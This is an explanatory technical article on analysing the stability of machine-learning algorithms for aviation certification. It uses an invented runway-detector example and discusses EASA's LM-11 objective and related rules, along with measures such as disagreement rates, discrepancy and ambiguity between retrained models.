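# Stability of learning algorithms: how it is analysed and what it contributes to certifying a trained model

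## What it means for a learning algorithm to be stable

A learning algorithm takes a collection of examples and produces a model. Given photographs labelled "runway" or "no runway", for instance, it produces a classifier that assigns one of those labels to new photographs. The algorithm is stable if small changes in what goes into training cause only small changes in how the resulting model behaves. Statisticians used the word this way well before deep learning. Breiman (1995), in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, called a regression procedure stable if its equations "do not change drastically with small changes in the data".

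The regressions that Breiman compared have only one result once the data are fixed. Training a neural network has more inputs than that, and one can write the learning algorithm as a function of four of them:

A(S, r, h, p) = f

Here S is the training set, and the seed r is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The hyperparameters h are settings that the developer chooses beforehand, such as the learning rate, and p is the computing platform, which consists of the hardware and the software libraries. The result f is the trained model, which maps an image x to an output f(x). A training run is one execution of A. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) uses a more compact notation, in which φ(x, L) is the prediction at input x by a predictor built from learning set L. The prediction depends on both x and L, and a stability analysis of the algorithm keeps x fixed and varies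 L.

"Small" has to be defined for both the algorithm's input and its output. Replacing one image out of 20,000 is clearly a small change to the input. A new seed is neither a small change nor a large one, since seed 7 is no nearer to seed 8 than to seed 5,000, so for the seed the question is whether an arbitrary choice matters. Outputs should be compared by the trained models' behaviour rather than their weights, because two networks can hold the same neurons in a different order, with very different lists of weights, and still compute exactly the same function.

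### A runway detector and its assessor

Suppose a company is building a classifier that decides whether an image from an aircraft's camera shows a runway. The company has 20,000 training images and 10,000 separate test images. The classifier is allowed to misclassify at most 3% of images, which would be 300 of the test images.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a real project of this kind, a runway detector from the autonomous-flight company Xwing. The project used 28,442 training images, 5,000 of them synthetic, and 3,488 test images. The task was harder because the detector had to locate the corners of the runway. The illustrative requirement applied to whole landings and allowed at most one failure in 10,000 approaches.

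Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its safety requirements. For aircraft, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The strictest requirements limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, and nobody can test a finished product for long enough to observe such a low rate. The assessor therefore also examines the process that made the product for errors that testing would miss.

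For ordinary aviation software, the process evidence links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check that code. Nobody wrote the weights of a neural network, so requirements can't be traced past the training run in this way. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why learning is awkward to certify. Learning is stochastic, whereas classical software is essentially deterministic, and data rather than instructions determine the behaviour. A stability analysis addresses both, so it has a place in what EASA calls learning assurance (the planned activities that give confidence in a machine-learning component's development), even if Durand and colleagues would rest the certification case mainly on the finished model and its test data.

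### How a network is trained, and where chance enters

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which we can collect into one list θ. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the output is on a given example. Stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights, draws a small batch of b training examples, calculates in which direction the average loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction:

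θ_new = θ_old − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ_old)

The sum runs over the batch, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate. With batches of 50, one pass through the runway training set takes 400 steps, and thirty passes take 12,000. The initial weights are random, and so is the order of the images, because the software usually shuffles them before each pass. Augmentation alters images at random (Durand and colleagues added blur, rotation, fog and snow, among other things), and dropout, if used, switches off a random part of the network at each step. The seed determines all of these random choices.

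Two training runs with identical data, seed and settings don't necessarily perform identical arithmetic. A computer rounds after every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor spreads long sums over thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time unless the developer forces a fixed order. Because of this nondeterminism, the two runs can differ in the last digit after one step, and each later step starts from that difference.

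According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even expert practitioners often fail to anticipate characteristic qualitative effects that the training distribution, or the order in which the data are presented, has on the course of learning.

### Replacing one data point by hand

Averaging is a simple example of a stable procedure. If n numbers all lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of them with another number in that range changes the average by at most 1/n. With 20,000 numbers, the change is at most 0.00005.

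Ridge regression behaves in much the same way. It fits a line while penalising large coefficients, and for a line y = wx through the origin the solution is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Take the five points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5) with λ = 5. Both sums equal 55, so w = 55/60, about 0.917. Now replace (3, 3) by (3, 4). The upper sum rises to 58 and w becomes 58/60, about 0.967. One fifth of the data set has changed and the slope has moved by 0.05.

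A decision tree behaves differently. It classifies an image by a series of yes/no splits. For the first split, training picks the feature that best separates the classes. Suppose a tree is trained on ten images and can split on two features: whether a detector found two parallel edges, and whether it found the white stripes that mark a runway's threshold.

| Image | Runway in the picture | Parallel edges | Threshold stripes |
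|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6–8 | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | yes | no |

A split on edges gets only image 10 wrong, while a split on stripes gets images 5 and 9 wrong, so the tree splits on edges. If image 5 is replaced with a different runway photograph, in which snow hides the edges but the stripes are clear, edges fail on two images and stripes on only one, so the tree splits on stripes instead. (The Gini impurity, which much tree software uses instead of a count of mistakes, leads to the same two choices.) Both one-split trees misclassify one image in ten of their own training data, so the error rate alone would not reveal the change. Yet they give different outputs on three images in ten, in either version of the data set. In a deeper tree the change can affect more of the splits, since every later split works inside the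 branches that the first one created.

Instability can arise when an algorithm makes a discrete choice between two nearly tied candidates. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) found this in subset selection, a form of regression that keeps a few variables and discards the rest, where changing a single data case can change which variables are kept. He also classed trees and neural networks as unstable, and ridge regression and nearest-neighbour regression as stable. His definition was explicitly heuristic and his detailed evidence came from linear regression, so his classification is little evidence of how unstable modern neural networks are.

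Breiman also argued that instability matters in practice because it makes model selection less reliable. A developer usually trains several candidate models, estimates the error of each and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. With an unstable procedure, those estimates are noisy, so the developer is more likely to keep the wrong candidate. The resulting loss of accuracy can be a substantial fraction of the total prediction error.

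### Perfectly stable and useless

Raising λ from 5 to 545 in the earlier ridge regression gives a slope of 55/600 before the replacement and 58/600 after it, a shift of 0.005. This makes the procedure ten times as stable, but a slope of about 0.09 is far too small for data that lie on a line of slope 1. In the limit of an infinite penalty, the slope is zero whatever the data, so no replacement can change it.

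In the runway example, the equivalent is a learning algorithm that ignores its inputs and always returns a classifier that outputs "no runway". Replacing a training image, changing the seed or using a different processor does not change this classifier. If half of the images show a runway, its error rate is 50%, while the permitted maximum is 3%.

The constant classifier does have one advantage, a small generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's expected error on new data and its error on the training data. It is about as bad on new images as on training images. If a trained runway network had a training error of 1% and an expected error of 2.8%, its gap would be 1.8 percentage points. Breiman's example of a large gap is a tenth-degree polynomial fitted to 20 noisy points from a parabola. The polynomial passes close to the points but oscillates between them and predicts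 new ones badly. Stability and a small gap tend to go together, roughly because a model that depends little on any one example should do about as well on that example as on a new one (theorems make this precise). But a small gap only means that the training error is close to the expected error, and both can still be very high.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish approximation error, which comes from choosing a family of functions that contains no good solution, from estimation error, which comes from having only a sample of the data, and optimisation error, which comes from a search that stops short of the best function in the family. Replacing training images affects estimation error, and changing the seed mostly affects optimisation error. The constant classifier's excess error is all approximation error, which greater stability will not reduce, so a stability figure is useful only alongside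 an accuracy figure.

### Five properties that share a vocabulary

Engineers use "stable" and related terms for at least five properties, and they can easily record evidence for one as evidence for another in the certification file.

| Property | What changes | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | training data, seed, data order, hyperparameters | the resulting models behave alike |
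| Stability of the trained model | the input to one fixed model, slightly | the output stays nearly the same |
| Robustness | operating conditions, including adverse ones | the model still performs well |
| Convergence | nothing; it concerns a single run | the loss settles and does not blow up |
| Exact reproducibility | nothing; the run is a repeat | the second model is identical to the first |

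The top two rows cause the most confusion, partly because the documents use different terms. The glossary of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) has separate entries for the algorithm and the model. The ISO/IEC draft international standard 24029-3 reserves "stability" on its own for unchanged output under specified changes to the input, which is the trained-model sense. Durand and colleagues, following an earlier EASA report, call the two properties "algorithm robustness" and "model robustness". Either property can exist without the other. A training procedure might produce the same classifier every time, and that classifier might change its output when one pixel changes. Or ten runs might produce ten classifiers that each tolerate sensor noise but disagree with one another about hazy images.

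Robustness differs from the stability of a trained model because it concerns whether the model's outputs are correct. A runway classifier that outputs "no runway" for every foggy image is stable in fog, but an aircraft that relies on it will fail to detect the runway. EASA's robustness tests for adverse conditions also include inputs from outside the training distribution and deliberate attacks, which go well beyond slight changes to the input.

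Convergence concerns a single run. Suppose the loss is w², whose gradient is 2w. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − 2η). With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.8 and w shrinks towards the minimum at zero; with η = 1.1 the factor is −1.2 and w grows in magnitude without limit. Engineers call the second case unstable training, but two runs can both converge and still produce models that disagree. Training can also fail less dramatically. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) analysed a series of language models trained repeatedly with different seeds, and treated one run of the 410-million-parameter model separately because learning had failed in it. The broad patterns agreed across the remaining seeds. A measure of spread that includes a failed run describes neither that run nor the ordinary variation between seeds.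 Omitting the run without reporting it is worse, because it hides that the algorithm fails on some seeds, which is itself a form of instability.

Developers can often achieve exact reproducibility if they are disciplined. Durand and colleagues ran their software in deterministic mode and took a snapshot of the code, its dependencies and the hardware configuration for every training session. They also recommend recording the data, the initial weights and the seeds. Exact reproducibility helps with audits and finding bugs, but it is not evidence of stability. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed why in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, changed the weights of one copy very slightly, and continued training both copies with identical batches and identical random choices. Each copy's training was exactly repeatable, yet when the change came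 early in training, altering a single weight was enough to send the two copies to different solutions. The same change later in training did not have this effect.

Their main measure was the loss barrier, the rise in training loss along a straight line from one set of final weights to the other. A high barrier means that the two networks ended up in different low-loss regions, but both may classify equally well, and the barrier doesn't by itself give the share of images on which their outputs differ. For the runway detector, somebody would have to count those images. The count can also support the company's case. Parallel arithmetic can make the weights of two runs differ from the eighth decimal place onwards, so that neither run exactly reproduces the other, but if the two classifiers assign the same classes to all 10,000 test images, the nondeterminism has made no difference detectable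 on the test set.

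## What certification rules ask for

For aircraft that need European approval, EASA asks for a stability analysis in its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as Issue 02. The paper is guidance and has no legal force of its own, but EASA can apply it to a project by citing it in a Certification Review Item, which sets out what the agency expects of one applicant (the company seeking approval). The guidance consists mainly of numbered objectives. Most come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's provisional idea of how an applicant could meet the objective. The guidance does not cover systems that keep learning in service, and EASA will not accept them for now.

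### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of aviation software as a V. The left arm descends from requirements through design to code, and the right arm climbs back through the tests, so that each level of design has a matching level of testing. The V has no step for collecting data or training a model. In a joint project in 2019 and 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, therefore widened it into a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe its steps in their report on a follow-up project. For the invented runway detector, the steps would run as follows:

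1. The company writes the requirements, including the 3% limit on errors.
2. It collects and labels images and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training anything, it chooses metrics, candidate architectures, a way of selecting among them, and the hardware and software for training.
4. It trains candidates and compares them on the validation images until one model performs well enough.
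5. It evaluates that model on the test images.
6. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. It checks that the converted model still performs as required and works with the rest of the system.
8. An independent check confirms that the company used the data correctly throughout, and the company verifies the finished system against its requirements.

The learning management (LM) objectives cover steps 3 to 5. LM-11, the objective on the stability of the learning algorithm, belongs to step 5. By then the company has narrowed down to one model, but it needs several to measure how much the algorithm's results vary. So it has to train more models than the product needs and decide which images to compare them on.

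Comparing the models on the test images is risky. EASA warns that if the developer has to go back and change the data or the training because of step 5, the test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one. Suppose the company trains ten runway classifiers, finds that they disagree too often on the 10,000 test images, and adjusts the algorithm until they agree. The test images have then influenced the design, so the error rate on them is no longer a fair estimate of the error rate on unseen images. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control. If the company is still adjusting the algorithm, it can avoid the problem by comparing the models on the validation images.

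### The wording of LM-11

EASA states the objective in one sentence: "The applicant should provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms." In the means of compliance, it lists three changes to the training data that could cause instability: replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors. Applicants "may" also consider random initialisation, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning, so these look optional and the changes to the data are the core of the analysis.

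The runway company could swap a few hundred of its 20,000 images for others taken under the same conditions, add camera noise to the images, or flip the labels on 200 of them (1%), and retrain after each change. It could then retrain on the original data from different starting weights. EASA's list doesn't include data order or the nondeterminism of parallel hardware, but its items are only examples, so both could be added.

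EASA does not specify a measure of stability, the size of the changes, the number of training runs or a threshold. Its wording allows the analysis to be a mathematical proof, retraining experiments or both. According to EASA, managing these effects should help to demonstrate that the algorithm is stable and that the learning process is repeatable. Fixing the seed and the software versions would help to demonstrate only repeatability, since exact reproducibility is not evidence of stability.

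EASA credits the list of data changes to section 6.4.1 of its first report with Daedalean, whose public version appeared in March 2020. The worked example in that report was a visual landing guidance system, which is similar to the runway detector. The second joint project covered running networks on aircraft hardware, explainability and safety assessment, with the detection of other aircraft as its example. The published basis for LM-11 is therefore more than six years old and predates much of the experimental work on how repeated training runs differ.

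### The objectives around it

LM-11 overlaps with several other objectives, and an applicant can use some of the same training runs for more than one of them.

| Objective | What the applicant provides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | metrics and acceptable levels, set before training | nothing yet |
| LM-04 | bounds on the generalisation gap | the training sample, in theory |
| LM-07-SL | evidence that training is reproducible, and a choice of model family that balances bias and variance | the training sample |
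| LM-08 | evidence that bias and variance meet the levels set earlier | unclear |
| LM-11 | an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | training data, and possibly initialisation, optimiser and hyperparameters |
| LM-12 | tests of the trained model's stability | the model's inputs, for example through sensor noise |
| LM-13 | tests of the trained model's robustness | operating conditions, including snow, fog and attacks |

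Under LM-02 the applicant sets acceptable levels for "model robustness and stability metrics". These metrics seem to concern the trained model rather than the learning algorithm, whose stability LM-11 covers. EASA explains that the size of a perturbation should be representative of the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Those conditions can include haze and camera noise, but not a wrong label in the training set. EASA therefore never clearly tells the applicant to set an acceptance level for the algorithm's stability. It would still be sensible to set one (how to choose it is a separate problem) and record it under LM-02. The applicant would then have to verify it under LM-10, along with the other learning requirements.

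In LM-07-SL (SL stands for supervised learning), EASA asks for a model family that is complex enough to fit the task and simple enough to avoid high variance, "in order to ensure reproducibility". EASA doesn't seem to use "reproducibility" to mean identical weights. Variance, in the usual statistical sense, is how much predictions change when the algorithm learns from a different sample of data. EASA suggests estimating it by k-fold sampling or bootstrapping. In ten-fold sampling, the runway company would divide its 20,000 training images into ten parts and train ten models, leaving out a different part each time. Each model would learn from 18,000 images, and any two models would share 16,000 of them. Bootstrapping draws each new training set at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. The company could also use the models from either method for LM-11, although leaving out a tenth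 of the data is a much larger change than replacing one image.

Under LM-08, EASA measures bias as the mean of the "in sample error" (the error on the training data) and variance as the statistical variance of that error. This definition of variance is harder to use because it doesn't specify whether the variance is taken over images or over training runs.

If the variance is taken over images, it adds nothing to the mean for a classifier that is simply right or wrong, because it can be calculated from the mean. With a training error of 1%, for example, it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the variance is taken over training runs, it can miss the instability that matters. Ten networks that have each memorised the training set all have zero training error, so the variance is zero, yet they may disagree about new images. An applicant would do better to state the usual definition of stability and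 measure how predictions on held-out images change between runs.

LM-04 connects to LM-11 through theory. It calls for quantifiable bounds on the generalisation gap, and one way to derive such bounds is to prove that the algorithm is stable. EASA's own example uses the complexity of the model family instead:

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With n = 20,000, δ = 0.05 and d = 1,000, the bound is about 0.43. A guarantee that the gap is below 43 percentage points is useless to a company that must keep its total error under 3%. The VC dimension of a neural network is also usually far above 1,000. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant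 has an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it suggests using a large test set to compute bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity.

The guidance sets stricter requirements for the finished model. The applicant has to test its stability across the whole operational design domain (LM-12), confirm that the tests covered that domain (LM-16), and test stability again after converting the model for the aircraft's computer (IMP-09). EASA's list of activities under LM-16 doesn't include a check on the LM-11 analysis, so the depth of that analysis is largely for the applicant and the assessor to agree on.

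### Which projects have to do it

Aviation authorities scale their demands to the harm a failure could do. For an airborne item, the development assurance level runs from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to D, where the consequences are minor. EASA's table of objectives appears to require LM-11 at levels A, B and C and to leave it to the applicant's discretion at D. An applicant should confirm this reading with the agency before relying on it.

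EASA also excludes some systems at first, because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives lack a means of compliance. It excludes airborne machine-learning items at levels A and B, and those in ground-based air-traffic systems at the equivalents of levels A, B and C. If LM-11 does stop being compulsory below level C, only airborne projects at level C will both have to satisfy it and be eligible for approval under the current limits.

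The runway detector's level depends largely on what the aircraft does with its output. If the aircraft uses the output to land itself, the safety assessment would probably put the detector at level A or B, and EASA would currently reject it, however stable its training. A detector that only draws a pilot's attention to a runway might be put at C or D. The company couldn't lower the level by adding a second, conventional detector and arguing that the two share responsibility for safety, because EASA allows no such reduction inside a machine-learning component. If a later safety assessment raised the detector from D to C, the company would have to supply the evidence required at C. For LM-11, that could mean recovering the old training set-up and running it again, which is a good reason to archive the set-up.

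When an applicant buys a trained model or downloads an open-source one, EASA lets it take credit for LM-11 from the model's documentation. The objective applies in full only if the documentation is insufficient, which is usually the case unless the supplier has done its own stability analysis. Meeting the objective is then difficult, because retraining requires the original data and code, and suppliers often share neither. LM-02 doesn't apply to these models, so nobody has to set acceptable levels in advance. The applicant still has to test the stability of the final, converted model under IMP-09.

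Transfer learning takes a model that has already learned one task and trains it further on another. The runway company might start from a network trained on millions of everyday photographs, freeze the early layers, which detect edges and colours, and train only the last layers on its own images. All the objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 apply to this further training. For the starting model, EASA asks for a functional analysis, the deactivation of unused functions, and particular attention to documentation, versioning and quality assurance, but it doesn't separately ask for a stability analysis. The LM-11 analysis therefore seems to cover only the further training, with the starting model held fixed. A different starting model could produce a different runway detector, but the applicant apparently wouldn't have to investigate that.

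An approved model can also need a new analysis later. EASA distinguishes four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Does LM-11 apply again? |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | approval for another airport | yes |
| Application | an aircraft detector now has to detect drones | yes |
| Development environment | a newer version of the training software | yes |
| Inference platform | a new on-board computer | no, the earlier analysis stands |

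Even if the data and the task stay the same, a new version of the training software may initialise weights differently, use another random number generator or add numbers in another order, so a measurement made with the old version may not hold for the new one. A new on-board computer doesn't affect training, but it can affect how the finished model behaves, so the applicant repeats the IMP-09 tests.

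### Whether the MLEAP project supplied a method

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, on the objectives it considered most difficult. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project. They worked on three real applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft from photographs, and helping drones avoid collisions. The final report is EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

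By its own account, MLEAP's robustness task set out to evaluate methods for situations where a trained model encounters corrupted or naturally noisy inputs, which LM-12 and LM-13 cover. The researchers' outline of the project includes no retraining on altered data or with different seeds, so MLEAP does not appear to have tested how models change with their training data, the property that LM-11 concerns. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that MLEAP had addressed "algorithm and model robustness", which could suggest otherwise because Durand and colleagues use "algorithm robustness" for the LM-11 property.

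The concept paper fits this reading. EASA wrote there that it expected MLEAP to improve the means of compliance for LM-04, LM-13 and LM-14 (the check of the generalisation bounds on test data), but did not say this about LM-11. One MLEAP finding is indirectly relevant to meeting LM-11 with a proof. The researchers reviewed methods for bounding the generalisation gap and warned that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. Such a measure can rank a network that does better on new data below one that does worse.

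### The state of the rules in October 2026

EASA intended Issue 02 as a basis for formal rules, which it has begun to write. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the draft responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and fit the general framework to the rules of each branch of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* describes this work as part of a "consolidation phase" that runs until 2027.

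On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to symbolic AI, reinforcement learning, and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

Reinforcement learning would complicate LM-11. A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error, so its earlier actions determine much of the data it learns from. The first change on EASA's current list, replacing one data point while keeping the others fixed, is therefore unrealistic, because a different early experience would have led to different later ones.

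EASA's public summaries of the two drafts describe their scope but don't mention LM-11 or a replacement for it. In a September 2026 paper, EASA suggested questions that authorities could ask applicants. One was how the applicant had verified the model's performance, generalisation and robustness, but none was about the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA also wrote in that paper that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it", which is the reasoning behind LM-11. All this is only weak evidence of whether the drafts keep LM-11 or drop it. An applicant who starts now should work to Issue 02, the latest issue EASA has finalised, and compare its wording with both drafts before agreeing a plan with the agency.

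EASA also plans to draw on an industry standard when it completes its means of compliance. A joint committee of SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe has been writing this standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which sets out a development process for machine learning in aircraft and air-traffic systems. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has turned to a special condition, which adds requirements where the existing specifications don't cover a new technology. The CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to EASA's framework and states that the current specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate.

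### Rules outside aviation

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain consistent performance in these areas throughout their lifecycle. The article is mainly about the system in use, but two of its requirements concern training. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. Developers must also take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training set. Poisoning is closely related to instability because the attacker relies on a limited number of altered examples having a large effect on the model. Article 15 does not, however, require developers to analyse the algorithm's stability. The article applies to aircraft only indirectly, through rules that EASA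 is now drafting.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 uses "stability" to mean the stability of the trained model, so a company that followed it in full could have evidence for LM-12 but none for LM-11.

The United States Food and Drug Administration comes closer to regulating the learning algorithm, because it expects medical software to change after approval. A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the procedure for retraining and testing each new version, and the risks involved. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application each time. The procedure must include performance criteria for every retrained model. Two successive versions could both meet these criteria and still give different results for many patients, unless the maker chooses to add a limit on such differences.

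## Deciding what to vary, what to measure and how much spread to accept

A company that wants to limit the differences between retrained models has to decide which changes to make to the training, how to measure their effect, and how large an effect to accept. EASA leaves these decisions to the applicant. The company should make them before the first run, because once it has seen the results, it can easily end up choosing the measure that makes them look best.

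### What to vary

Each change should stand for something that could have gone differently during development, or that could happen later. For the invented runway detector, the list might look like this:

| What changes | What the company does | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| One training image | replaces it with another from the same flight | the camera happened to record a different frame |
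| Some labels | flips 200 of the 20,000 (1%) | labelling mistakes |
| The whole training set | draws a new one at random from the original | a different data-collection campaign |
| The seed | uses 8 instead of 7 | an arbitrary number that somebody typed |
| The data order alone | reshuffles, with the same starting weights | a rewritten program that reads the files in another order |
| Hyperparameters | lowers the learning rate slightly | another engineer's equally defensible choice |
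| Software or hardware | retrains with a newer library or processor | the company replaces its training computers |

Replacing one image is the smallest change in the table, but its effect is hard to isolate by retraining. Training can amplify tiny disturbances, as Kwok and colleagues showed by slightly changing single weights, so a difference between two runs may be weak evidence of that image's effect. The one-image change is mainly useful in mathematical proofs.

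For labelling mistakes, the company needs to know its own error rate, which it could estimate by asking experts to relabel 1,000 randomly chosen images. If they correct 10, flipping 1% of the training labels is realistic. Those flips add to the roughly 200 mistakes already in the set, so the retrained model learns from about twice the usual number. People probably mislabel hazy images more often than clear ones, so the company could concentrate its flips on hazy images.

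Leaving out resampling can make an algorithm look more stable than it is. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested this on artificial data. Half of their test points came from a region where both labels were equally common, so equally good models should split evenly there. They trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed set of 8,000 points, varying only the seed, the depth and the splitting rule, and the trees made similar predictions in that region. Only 200 trees trained on random samples of the same points showed far more of the expected disagreement. They found a similar pattern in American survey data on employment. Changing the seed may reveal more disagreement in neural networks because, unlike decision trees, they start from random weights. The company still can't assume that changing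 the seed has the same effect as collecting new data.

Resampling whole flights or whole airports better approximates the data from a different campaign than resampling single images does. Consecutive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so if the company draws single images, almost every flight will still appear in every new training set.

A developer can also vary the random choices that a seed controls one at a time. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and dropout. They trained 100 models for each source of chance while holding the other two fixed, and then 100 more with all three varying. On one data set of spoken letters, varying only the data order produced a clearly smaller spread in accuracy than varying all three, so a developer who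 varied only the data order would have missed part of the spread.

Separate seeds don't prevent every accidental change. If the company deletes an image, the software shuffles 19,999 items instead of 20,000 and generally puts them in a different order, even with the same seed. Replacing the image instead of deleting it avoids this.

Hyperparameters should stay within the range the developer might reasonably have chosen. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, suggest treating models as competitors if their error rates are too close for the data to show which would do best in use. For a 3% error rate measured on 10,000 images, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points, so settings whose error rates differ by 0.1 or 0.2 points are practically tied. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed a margin of ten percentage points in their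 experiments, which would be far too wide here because it would admit runway detectors with a 13% error rate.

### Why not compare the weights

The distance between two lists of weights is easy to calculate, but merely reordering the neurons can make it large. Take a network with two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output):

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −3x)

A network with two hidden units has weights (1, −3) into them and (2, 5) out of them. Swapping the units changes the weights to (−3, 1) and (5, 2) but leaves the network's function the same. The distance between the two lists of weights is √(4² + 4² + 3² + 3²), or about 7.1. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings.

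A small distance between weights can also mislead. Suppose a classifier outputs "runway" whenever its score is above zero. If many images have scores close to zero, a slight shift in one weight can change the output on all of them. Some proofs use weight distance, but they compare two runs that start from the same weights and add a bound on how quickly the loss can change as the weights move.

### Error rates, overall and in the worst condition

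The simplest measure of behaviour is the run-to-run spread of the error rate, given as a standard deviation or range. If ten retrained runway detectors have error rates between 2.4% and 2.9%, all ten meet the 3% requirement.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between operating conditions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 test images show fog. A detector makes 290 errors, 10 of them in fog. After retraining, it still makes 290 errors, but 60 of them are in fog. The overall error rate is still 2.9%, but the error rate in fog has risen from 2% to 12%.

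Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certification*, found the same problem in a network that predicts how close parts of an aircraft's fuselage are to structural failure. For one type of failure, the predictions matched the true values almost perfectly overall, with an R² of 0.999, but a few errors were extreme. When they sorted the errors by stringer (the stiffeners that run along the fuselage), the scatter was much wider for a handful of stringers than for the rest. They also tracked the sign of each error, because overestimating the risk of failure is safer than underestimating it. They examined a single trained model. For a stability analysis, the runway company would repeat the breakdown for every retrained model and report the highest error rate in each condition. It would need enough images in each condition, because with only 200 fog images and a true error rate of 3%,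 the standard deviation from chance is 1.2 percentage points, and the worst of ten runs could look alarming by chance alone.

### How far two accurate models can disagree

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models give different outputs. For more than two models, the company can average this rate over all pairs (45 pairs for ten models). When the second model is an update of the first, researchers call the changed outputs churn, as in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024).

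Error rates restrict this figure only loosely. Let a be the share of images that only the first model gets wrong, b the share that only the second gets wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. Then

e₁ = a + c and e₂ = b + c

The models differ in correctness on a + b of the images, which equals e₁ + e₂ − 2c. This is largest when the models share no errors. With c = 0 it equals e₁ + e₂, assuming that the two error rates add up to no more than 100%. It is smallest when the more accurate model's errors are all shared. Then c is the smaller of the two error rates, and the difference is |e₁ − e₂|. So

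|e₁ − e₂| ≤ a + b ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two runway detectors with 3% error may therefore disagree on anywhere from none of the test images to 6% of them, which is 600 images. If their errors were statistically independent, they would disagree on 5.82%. With only two possible outputs, the detectors disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. With more classes, two wrong models can also disagree with each other, but the disagreement rate has the same limits.

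Marx and colleagues prove a version of the upper limit for a baseline model and any competitor whose error rate is at most ε higher. If the baseline has error rate R, the two models can disagree on at most a fraction 2R + ε of the inputs.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and changed scores

Marx and colleagues also define two measures for a set of competing models. Discrepancy is the largest share of outputs that would change if one competitor replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline. In their smallest example, four classifiers each misclassify 25 of 100 points and any two disagree on 50, the most their error rates allow. Discrepancy is 50%, but ambiguity is 100% because at least one competitor contradicts the baseline on every point. In data on criminal reoffending, with competitors at most one percentage point less accurate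 than the best model, they found a discrepancy of over 17% and an ambiguity of 44%.

For the runway detector, suppose each of ten retrained models disagrees with the original on 100 of 10,000 images, so discrepancy is 1%. If all ten disagree with the original on the same 100 images, ambiguity is also 1%, and the company can examine those images. If each disagrees on a different 100, with no overlap, ambiguity is 10%. Adding another model can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so readers need to know the number of models to interpret the figure.

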